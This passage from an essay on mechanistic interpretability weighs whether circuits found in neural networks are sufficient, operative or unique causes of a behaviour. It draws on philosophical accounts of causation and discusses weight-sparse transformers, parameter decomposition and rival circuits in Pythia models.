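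Removal in Strevens's sense also differs from ablation, because setting a component to zero specifies its state, while removing it leaves its state open. If a circuit remained sufficient after every condition on the rest of the network was removed, it would be sufficient whatever the rest of the network did, which is a much stronger result than passing an ablation test.

How wide R can be depends on how precisely one describes the manifestation. Strevens points out that if the effect is the exact path of every fragment of the jar, almost any physical influence on the breaking counts as a cause. Similarly, if the manifestation is the exact probability of every next word, almost any change to the rest of the network could change it. R would then shrink almost to a single point, and the complex would hardly differ from the whole weight set. If the manifestation is only that "Mary" scores higher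 than "John", R can be much wider.

R must also be described without mentioning the behaviour, or it will be circular in the same way as the region G of weight space. One could require each outside component to stay among the values it takes on ordinary text, and then test whether K is sufficient throughout that range. Common practice is much less demanding. When a test fixes the outside components at their averages, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), R has only one member.

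### Working parts in untrained networks

A further weakness of testing a circuit with the rest of the network switched off is that the circuit can perform a task in isolation even though the whole network has never had any tendency to perform it.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* with image classifiers whose weights were random. They scored each weight, kept the highest-scoring fixed percentage in each layer, and set the others to zero. They then used labelled images to adjust the scores, changing which weights they kept but never the weights' values.

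On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, "What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?" reports that a subnetwork of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 classified 73.3% of the images correctly. The subnetwork contained 30% of the network's weights, or 20.6 million. A fully trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, achieved the same accuracy, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50, with 69 million, reached 78.1%.

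The method worked worst when it kept very few of the weights or nearly all of them. As the share of weights kept approached 100%, the outputs became random, as expected of an untrained network. The subnetwork is therefore sufficient for classifying images when the other weights are set to zero, but the intact network has no disposition to classify images that the subnetwork could explain.

Ramanujan and colleagues attribute the result to the very large number of subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being as good as a trained network, and we treat the S subnetworks as independent, the probability that none is good enough is (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. There are roughly 2^61,000,000 ways to choose 30% of 69 million weights, so the search can encode a great deal of information about the images in its choice of weights.

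Shen, Yao and colleagues later extended the finding in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021). They made the different layers of a translation model by selecting different weights from the same random matrix. The model scored 29.45 on one translation benchmark in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. When they added word vectors from a trained model, it scored 34.14, which is 98% of a small trained transformer's score.

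The effect can occur without removing weights. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes a method that gives each connection a fixed list of random values and selects one value from each list. With eight values per connection, a six-layer network outperformed a conventionally trained network of the same design on CIFAR-10.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, cites findings of this kind as a reason for caution about circuits in trained language models. One reader of the post replied that the search is like sorting through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one finds a usable screw. Finding one would not prove that we can learn nothing about a screw's purpose from its shape. The objection is fair in that subnetworks of random networks do not show that the circuits researchers find in trained networks are artefacts, but they do show that a part's success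 in isolation is not enough to establish that it is operative in the whole. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from the full network as it runs.

The size of the circuit also matters, because a search for a very small circuit has less room to create an ability that the network did not have. Choosing 12 parts from 100,000 allows about 2^170 possibilities, a tiny fraction of the number available in Ramanujan and colleagues' search.

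### Weight-sparse transformers

The best case for circuits so far comes from networks trained to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

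They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. Each circuit consisted of individual neurons, channels of attention heads, and individual reads from and writes to the residual stream. They froze every part outside the circuit at its average over the training data. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

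The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it makes the matching mark more likely. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the circuit's nine. When the rest of the network is held at its average values, the circuit performs the task almost perfectly.

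Gao and colleagues also present evidence from tests with the rest of the network running. When they ablated only the circuits, performance on the tasks fell severely. They then used a circuit to predict errors in an intact model. The task was to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was nested inside another. According to their analysis, the model detects nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a very long nested list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list with only one bracket.

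The intact model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list also caused the sparse model to close two brackets when one was correct. If the bracket circuit worked only in isolation, there would be no reason to expect these errors. The circuit therefore probably operates in the whole network, and it also performs the task when everything else is frozen at its average.

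Its sufficiency over a wider range is less certain. Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that other researchers proposed in 2022. Among other things, this test requires that each part outside the circuit can take any value it takes on the training data without affecting the result. In early experiments, Gao's team found this much harder to satisfy than a test that replaces those values with their averages. They also rescaled and shifted the final scores of their pruned models, and said it was unclear whether this was justified in general.

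They defend averages because an implausible state in the rest of the network should usually harm performance, not improve it. That is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but the search selects circuits that perform well in this state, so it may find the unusual ones whose performance the state improves.

Drori found such exceptions after training similar sparse models on simple stories. One task was to supply the right pronoun in sentences like "when Rita ..., she". Drori then made the task nonsensical by requiring "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 parts still gave the required words with more than 95% accuracy. That circuit was larger than the one for the ordinary task, which needed about 10 parts, but it was not enormous.

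Even circuits for real tasks could work differently from the whole model. In the intact network, one attention head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. After pruning, it attended equally to every word and picked out the name only because its remaining channels responded to little else. Some parts also changed roles, including one that distinguished questions from other sentences in a pruned network but not in the intact one.

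Another test used sentences in which one person urges another to do something, and the model must choose "him" or "her" for the person named first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, which a circuit could also solve by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the circuits found in those 77 searches gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender, although the intact model completed 81% of those sentences correctly. These circuits were sufficient on the sentences used to find them, but they cannot account for the model's wider ability.

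This evidence does not transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori usually set the rest of the network to zero, which gave smaller circuits. Drori says that using averages instead might have given more faithful circuits, but would have required about 100 parts for the pronoun task. The normalisation steps also contributed to the problem by amplifying the weak signals that remained when most of the network was off. When Drori froze these steps at their normal scale, the circuits became much larger.

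An isolated circuit can also be sufficient without being necessary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 story prompts in a model built for testing such methods. When run alone, 14 of the circuits recovered at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word. Removing the circuit from the full model cut that probability at least fivefold in 11 cases, but much of it remained on some prompts, which suggests that other pathways support the same word. The circuit may still have contributed on those prompts, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle in the earlier example even though Billy's throw would have broken it otherwise.

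Different behaviours can also share weights in weight-sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an identifiable function, far more than in ordinary models, but notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and they expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large. When Leo Gao announced the work in a 2025 forum post of the same title, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

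## Parts that suffice whatever the rest does

A circuit that works while the rest of the network is held at its average activations may depend on those averages. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this dependence. It divides a network's weights into parts and, for each input, searches for a small set that produces the network's usual output whether the other parts are on, off or partly on.

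### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition treats a network's weights as a single long vector and expresses it as a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. If a weight is 5, one component might supply 3 of it and another 2. A single weight can therefore belong to several mechanisms, and one mechanism can span many attention heads and layers.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach. It required the few components estimated to matter most for a given input to reproduce the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced those estimates with random ablations. Both papers tested only toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a small language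 model. A later paper, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), calls this version the state of the art.

Adversarial parameter decomposition looks for components with four properties:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- As few as possible are needed on any one input.
- Every subset that includes the needed components is sufficient for the network's output on that input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

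The method splits each weight matrix into many subcomponents. Each one responds to a single direction in the incoming activations and adds a multiple of a single vector to the matrix's output. A leftover component makes up any difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original matrix, and the method never counts it as needed.

Each subcomponent has a causal importance g for each position in a text, between 0 for unneeded and 1 for needed. A test multiplies the subcomponent by a strength m, which can be any number from g to 1:

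m = g + (1 − g)r, where 0 ≤ r ≤ 1.

A needed subcomponent therefore always runs at full strength, while an unneeded one can take any strength from 0 to 1, independently of the others. Because these tests scale weights, each layer of the altered network computes its activations from the input it receives, and the researcher doesn't have to choose substitutes.

Nobody can test every combination of strengths, so the method draws some at random and finds others with an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the strengths step by step to make the output as different as possible from the original. Training penalises the change in output under both kinds of sampling, the total importance assigned, and the size of the leftover component. It also penalises subcomponents that are needed often, which discourages the method from merging unrelated mechanisms into one.

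When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random sampling alone, an adversary could later find strengths for the supposedly unneeded parts that made the output worse than random.

### Why every subset matters

A weaker test would switch off all the unneeded components together and check that the output stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons for requiring a stronger one.

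Two components might cancel each other out, like the two copies of x₁ in the exclusive-or network, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one distorts the output. Both would be unneeded under the weaker test but needed under the stricter one, because a set that leaves them out is sufficient only relative to settings where the two are both on or both off.

The other reason is that a made-up decomposition could pass the weaker test. Suppose that for every text in the training data, someone invents a component that by itself gives the original network's output on that text. They label each component as needed only on its own text, and add one more component so that the sum equals the real weights. With everything unneeded switched off, this decomposition reproduces every output exactly, using only one component each time. But it is a giant lookup table, and its inventor never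 had to look inside the network. It would normally fail the stricter test, because the components invented for other texts would interfere if they were partly on.

The stricter test also excludes the subnetworks that Ramanujan and colleagues found in untrained image classifiers. The test requires a part to be sufficient under every combination, including the one with every part at full strength, which is the intact network. An intact untrained network classifies images at random, so no part of it is sufficient for correct classification under that combination.

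Allowing any strength from 0 to 1 is also much closer than ablation to removing a condition in Strevens's sense. The range in the circuit-plus-range candidate for a causal basis is then wide and easy to describe without mentioning the behaviour, which avoids circularity.

### The four-part network at every strength

In the four-part network, A and C each add s, B adds 1, D subtracts s, and the network acts if the total is at least 2. The parts have strengths a, b, c and d, each of which is 1 if the part is in the chosen set and can be anything from 0 to 1 otherwise. The table shows what happens for each set of three parts when s = 1.

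| Set at full strength | Total | Lowest possible total | Does the network always act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 − d | 2 | Yes |
| A, B and D | 1 + c | 1 | No |
| A, C and D | 1 + b | 1 | No |
| B, C and D | 1 + a | 1 | No |

No smaller set passes either. Adding a part to the chosen set fixes that part's strength at 1, which only removes combinations from the test, so a set that passes still passes when parts are added. Every single part and every pair is contained in at least one of the three sets that fail, and if the smaller set passed, the larger one would too. {A, B, C} is therefore the only proper subset of the network that passes.

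This is also the set that Mackie's account favours. The pairs that sufficed with everything else off no longer qualify. For example, {B, C} fails when A is off and D is on, although A and D cancel when both are on. Because the test includes strengths below 1, it also detects B, which patching and mean ablation miss.

The result depends on how the manifestation and the components are defined. If the manifestation is an exact total of 2 rather than the action, changing the strength of any part changes the output, so only the whole network passes. If A and D count as one component, {B, C} passes. Bushnaq and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty. Their method varies each subcomponent separately, even when several belong to one larger component, so it is stricter than a test that varies them together.

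Finally, the range only covers D up to its normal strength. If D could run at 1.5 times that strength, the total with A, B and C would be 1.5 and the network would not act. {A, B, C} is therefore sufficient for any weakening of D, but not for everything D might do.

### A small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They took the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores as given, and decomposed only the remaining 28 million or so parameters.

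The method had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were needed at each position in a text. When only the needed subcomponents ran, the model's prediction loss was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original had reached that loss of 2.94 about 12% of the way through its training, so the needed subcomponents leave out a good deal of its ability.

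Running the other subcomponents at random strengths improved the loss to 2.84. They do not seem to interfere much, and together they even help. "Unneeded" is therefore an approximate label, since parts that contributed nothing should not change the loss.

The choice of subcomponents could carry information about the answer, as it did in the untrained classifiers. There are roughly 2^1,400 ways to choose 205 subcomponents from 9,972. A separate neural network makes this choice by predicting the importances from the original model's activations. Going by its stated dimensions, that network has about 400 million weights in its layers, far more than the original model has. Setting the other subcomponents to random strengths offers some protection, because a choice that works only when they are all off would then do badly.

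The adversary did much more damage than random sampling. The table shows the divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, which is zero if the predictions are identical.

| Steps taken by the adversary | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that, for tokens drawn from the original model's predictions, the altered model typically assigns a bit less than half the original probability. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary of 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps and beyond, the altered model therefore does much worse than uniform guessing, even though the adversary never weakened a fully needed subcomponent, so the needed sets are not sufficient under every combination of strengths.

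### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues think requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network can contain more circuits than neurons if different inputs use different circuits. The inactive circuits then add a little noise to the computation. This noise is normally harmless because it largely cancels out.

For example, suppose that 500 inactive parts each add 0.01 to a total and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Together they contribute 0 whether all are on or all are off. If each has a random strength, their combined contribution is typically around 0.09 in either direction. But an adversary that keeps the positive parts and removes the negative ones raises the total by 5. No single part has much effect, and random tests would almost never find this combination.

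To discourage the adversary from exploiting noise on a single text, Bushnaq and colleagues made it use the same strengths for every text in a batch. The evaluation batches contained 128 texts, so noise on one text is unlikely to explain the results in the table. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect a better method could achieve much more robustness. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering which ablations someone might want to make when studying or editing the model.

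They also concede that the inactive circuits are slightly involved in computing the output. A description that leaves these circuits out is mostly but not completely faithful, which they consider worthwhile because the description is much shorter.

This concession leaves two ways to understand the causal basis. If the basis must be sufficient under every combination of strengths, it has to include these slightly involved parts, and might end up including most of the network. Alternatively, it could be sufficient under most combinations, much as an object can have a disposition if it responds in a suitable proportion of cases. That would require a way to weight the combinations. Uniform random sampling provides one, but it gives almost no weight to the combinations the adversary finds.

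In a forum post also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say the adversarial tests seemed important for finding which parts of a mechanism really mattered. They think this casts some doubt on subnetworks found in other ways. Their own results give reason for the same caution about adversarial decomposition, since an adversary stronger than the one used in training still breaks it.

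### From one input to many

A disposition covers many inputs, but the set of needed parts is specific to one input, or more precisely to one position in a text. In the four-part network, A, B and C are needed for the action when s = 1. When s = 0, no part is needed for inaction, because the network does not act at any combination of strengths.

One can therefore find a basis for a disposition by taking the union of the sets needed for all the relevant inputs. Suppose S₁ is sufficient on input x₁ and S₂ on input x₂, whatever the strengths of the other parts. Their union is then sufficient on both inputs, because it contains both sets. Bushnaq and colleagues want every subset to work partly so that researchers can combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of wider behaviour. If S₁ worked only when everything else was off, adding S₂ might break it, just as adding D to {A, B}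 stops the action.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tested this idea on the same language model. They decomposed only what the model used for chosen inputs and put everything else in a catch-all component. When the model processed the chosen inputs, an adversary could set this component's strength anywhere from 0 to 1.

The model completes two lines of Python from memory: "import numpy as" with "np", and "import pandas as" with "pd". In one experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model for each line separately and then for both together. If the parts needed for each line combine as expected, the joint decomposition should be the union of the separate ones. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had close matches in the separate ones: 18 in the numpy decomposition only, 19 in the pandas decomposition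 only and 32 in both. The other eight had no strong match.

They then decomposed the model for a much wider range of inputs, CSS code. The model needed about 90 subcomponents at a time, but the union of these sets contained 1,638, about 18 times as many, out of roughly 10,000 in the full decomposition. When only those 1,638 ran, the model's predictions stayed fairly close to the original's on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by at least 2 on every other language tested.

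Predicting CSS involves many dispositions, so this number does not show how large the basis of a single goal-disposition would be. That would depend on how the network produces the behaviour: the union should stop growing after a few kinds of circumstance if the network uses one mechanism throughout, but keep growing if it has a separate mechanism for each kind. The size of the union could therefore help distinguish two networks that behave identically.

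The union might also include more than a goal-disposition requires. These decompositions are meant to preserve the probability of every possible next token, so they may include parts that affect the wording but not the outcome. A goal-disposition also needs to manifest only in a large enough share of circumstances, so one could leave out parts that matter only in a few rare ones.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also edited parts while the rest of the network kept running, which is better evidence that those parts are operative. In a larger, 12-layer model, they selected two pairs of subcomponents specific to the numpy and pandas lines. They swapped the vectors that the subcomponents in each pair write, adjusting for scale, and didn't change the directions the subcomponents read from. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most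 other text hardly changed. The training procedure never rewarded this result directly. However, a short memorised phrase is an easy case, and Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that the method could miss some mechanisms when a network has several that do the same job.

A goal that a model pursues all the time might be harder to isolate. A reply in the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position of every text. Comparing which parts different inputs need would not distinguish a component that a goal-disposition rests on from other components if all of them are always in use.

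### What certificates cover

An adversary can find combinations that break a set of parts, but its failure to find any does not prove that none exist. Some recent methods provide guarantees, called certificates. These certificates guarantee different things, and not all of them concern the state of the rest of the network.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that decisions about which parts belong to a circuit would survive changes to the examples used to find it. Their method repeatedly deletes examples at random, runs an existing circuit search on the rest, and counts how often the search selects each part. If the search selects or rejects a part often enough, the method guarantees with high confidence that the decision would survive a certain number of changes to the examples. For instance, if each example has a 90% chance of deletion and the threshold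 for agreement is 90%, the guarantee covers any four additions, removals or replacements. Circuits found this way often performed better on unfamiliar images, but their sufficiency is an experimental result that the certificate does not cover.

Mahdavi and colleagues certified a fly-walking circuit as sufficient when the simulation's parameters vary, but they always held the omitted neurons at zero. The certificate applies only to a particular simulation, task, permitted loss and permitted failure rate. The circuit succeeded in all 32 draws, which by the usual calculation excludes only failure rates above about 9% with 95% confidence. A certified set can also preserve much less of the behaviour when the permitted loss is larger. In a simulation of a fly's entire central nervous system, Mahdavi and colleagues certified a set with an average loss of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with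 0.017 for the walking circuit.

Hadad and colleagues come closest to certifying that a circuit suffices whatever the rest of the network does. To certify one of their patching-robust circuits, they connect a copy of it to the full network. They feed one input to the copy and another, from a chosen region, to the full network, whose activations replace those outside the circuit. The verifier can then check replacement activations from every input in the region.

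They also certify circuits against small changes to the input while the rest of the network stays at zero. On four image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of circuits found without a proof at each step passed this test. All the circuits found with proofs passed, and they were only slightly larger on average. One can require both guarantees together, but each holds only for the chosen inputs, the chosen region and the permitted distance.

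A range of activations from other inputs differs from a range of strengths. It can include a strong activation that the current input would never cause, but it includes zero only if some input in the region produces zero. The four-part network illustrates the effect of this difference. In each row of the table, the set must produce the action when s = 1 and no action when s = 0, whichever of the stated settings the rest of the network is in.

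| Settings allowed for the rest | Smallest sets that pass |
|---|---|
| Off | {A, B}, {A, C} or {B, C} |
| Activations from a single run, with s = 0 or s = 1 | {A} or {C} |
| Any mixture of activations from the two runs | {A, C} |
| Any strength from 0 to 1 | {A, B, C} |

A alone passes when the activations come from a single run, because C and D always cancel within a run and B still adds 1. If the activations can come from different runs, C might add 0 while D subtracts 1, so the set must include C as well as A. B joins the set only when its strength can fall below 1. Even a circuit proven to pass for every activation the network could produce might therefore omit a constant push towards a goal.

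## Whether a behaviour has one minimal circuit

Proving that a circuit is sufficient does not rule out other sufficient circuits in the same network. In the four-part network, any of three minimal pairs can produce the same action when everything else is off, though one could dismiss that example as contrived. Researchers have also found alternative circuits for the same behaviour in trained networks, by counting them exhaustively in very small networks and by repeating the same search in language models.

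### Counting rivals in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs. The network was small enough that they could run every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 circuits that made no errors.

This count includes any working circuit that has a smaller working circuit inside it, so it is not a count of minimal circuits. But Méloux and colleagues say that preferring the sparsest circuit would not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation.

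They then trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these.

Results from such networks are hard to extrapolate to language models, which are far larger and trained to do far more. These two differences may have opposite effects on the number of explanations, where an explanation is a circuit together with a reading of each of its neurons as a logic gate. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. When they instead trained a network of fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates.

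### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in five open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each test sequence consists of unrelated words, five of which appear again at the end in the same order. The model has to supply the word that followed them the first time.

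Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in the models' training text. They drew the words from four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four, and made three separate sets of sequences for each of these five conditions. They ran the same automatic search on every set in every model, which gave 75 circuits. The search tests each connection in the network and discards it if corrupting it barely changes the output.

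The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, so it is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.37 for circuits from different word-frequency bands and 0.39 for circuits from the same band. Most of the variation therefore comes from repeating the search with new sequences, and very little from the frequency of the words.

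To test whether the circuits might still do different things, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions, which they call the universal core, and added the connections that appeared in only one. Adding the connections found only with rare words improved accuracy almost as much on the other bands as on rare words. If those connections did something special for rare words, the improvement should have been mainly on rare words.

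| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by the universal core | Gain on other bands as a share of gain on own band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

The universal core lost much of the circuits' accuracy, especially in the largest model. A looser core of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

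A test that finds no difference in function is informative only if it could have detected one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's examples, whereas connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

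Another experiment used the intact Pythia models rather than the circuits. The researchers replaced the internal state at the end of one sequence with the state from a sequence in another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second sequence at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both sequences came from the same band.

The circuits are not quite interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. When they repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, the circuits again differed in structure and transferred well between frequency bands, but the rare-word circuits were not consistently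 larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

The rival circuits do not seem to be independent backups. Removing any one of the 75 while leaving every other connection in place reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. If the model had another working circuit that shared no connections with the removed one, it should have preserved the behaviour, unless the remaining connections interfered with it.

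Some of the 75 may not be minimal. The search removes connections one at a time and allows a small change at each step, so some of the variation may come from arbitrary choices between connections that hardly matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their results directly support both this instability and the existence of several equivalent subgraphs. They leave open whether the models also contain separate pathways that do the same job.

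### Chosen connections and chosen components

A circuit can appear more or less accurate depending on whether a test keeps only the connections in the circuit or every outgoing connection from its components. For example, an attention head can affect every later component, but a search might keep only its connection to one later head.

In edge-level evaluation, only the chosen connections carry normal activations, and all the others carry corrupted ones. Node-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level, is more lenient. If at least one of a component's outgoing connections is chosen, they all carry normal activations, including those the search discarded.

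In the largest Pythia model, the universal core had an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the node level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The difference is so large in the largest model because its circuits kept about 2.8% of its connections but involved about 44% of its attention heads, so restoring everything those heads send out restores much of the network.

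A good node-level score is evidence that certain components are sufficient when all their outputs are intact, but it doesn't show that the chosen connections are sufficient on their own. Node-level scores are not always higher than connection-level scores, since the connections restored in a node-level test can also carry signals that oppose the behaviour. For the Mary and John circuit, Miller and colleagues found that testing connections gave higher scores than testing whole components.

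Node-level evaluation can also hide rival circuits. If two circuits have mostly the same components but different connections between them, a node-level test barely distinguishes them and gives both a high score.

### Recurring or specific

A basis for a disposition should recur across the circumstances in which the disposition manifests. To explain that disposition in particular, the basis should also matter more to it than to other dispositions. Li and Subramani measured both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, sentences like the one about Mary and John, and multiple-choice science questions.

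For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much patching each part of the network would affect the answer and kept the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit consists of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons.

Reuse is the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a task's circuit to zero and recorded how far accuracy on that task fell. They then subtracted the average fall on the same task when they set the other tasks' circuits to zero. The table gives results for EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching without patching each part separately.

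| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

When EAP-IG is used to find circuits of heads and blocks, removing the addition circuit hurts addition barely more than removing another task's circuit does. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found similar results for circuits of learned features in one of the models.

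Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 parts shared by the circuits for all six tasks were MLP blocks. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share it even if they rely on different neurons inside it. Some of the overlap may still be real. In Mackie's terms, parts that every task needs could belong to the causal field when someone asks why the model can add, just as oxygen does when someone asks why a house burned down.

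Excluding the parts that two tasks' circuits share does not usually isolate a circuit specific to one task. When Li and Subramani removed only the heads and blocks found in one task's circuit but not another's, they generally damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where removing the parts exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

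The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. For heads and blocks, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. But the methods only estimate the effects of patching, and their scores for the same parts agreed weakly (rank correlation 0.36), so at least one of them may often be wrong. The low overlap therefore does not show that each task has two bases in the model, one for each method.

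Li and Subramani removed circuits but never ran them alone, so these experiments also bear more on whether circuits are operative than on whether they are sufficient. The results vary even on whether the circuits are operative. Removing the neuron circuit for the Mary and John sentences left accuracy on those sentences unchanged.

### The common core and the union

Suppose a behaviour has several minimal sufficient circuits, all relative to the same settings of the rest of the network. Someone who still wants a single causal basis might identify it with what the circuits have in common.

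If two different circuits are both minimal by inclusion, neither contains the other, so the core they share is smaller than either and cannot be sufficient. In the four-part network with everything else off, any two of the pairs {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} overlap, but no part belongs to all three. The universal cores in the Pythia models are a less extreme case, since they keep between 14% and 71% of the circuits' accuracy.

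The parts in the core, those shared by every minimal circuit, are indispensable. If adding parts never stops a sufficient set from working, a part is in the core exactly when removing it alone from the intact network stops the behaviour. This is a good reason to count the core parts as operative, even though together they are not enough to produce the behaviour.

The looser core, which contains the connections found under at least three of the five conditions, performs nearly as well as the circuits themselves under the kind of corruption used to find them. On the agreement task it was also about the same size, with 28 to 367 connections depending on the model, while individual circuits averaged 30 to 386. But this is an experimental result and might not hold in another network. If each of three parts were sufficient alone, no part would appear in most of the circuits, and the looser core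 would be empty. In the four-part network it would be {A, B, C}, which is sufficient but not minimal. The looser core's membership also depends on which circuits the search finds.

The union of all the minimal circuits is sufficient for the behaviour if adding parts to a sufficient circuit never stops the behaviour. But sometimes it does. Suppose a network acts only when a total is exactly 1, and has two parts that each add 1 and a third that subtracts 1. The network acts when all three parts are on, and also when only one of the first two is on. When only the first two are on, the total is 2 and the network does not act.

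Even when the union of the minimal sufficient sets is itself sufficient for the behaviour, it is not minimal, because it contains several smaller sufficient sets. It is still attractive because, on the account of causal efficacy that McKitrick favours, a property is efficacious if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, so the union contains exactly the efficacious parts. There is also only one such union for a given range of settings.

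Finding the union of all minimal circuits would require finding every one of them. In the largest Pythia model, 90% of the connections specific to one condition turned up in only one of three repeated searches, so further searches would probably find more connections. The union might also include parts that serve only as backups, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Like Billy's rock, these parts could have produced the effect on an occasion when something else did.

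### The disjunction and the shared mechanism

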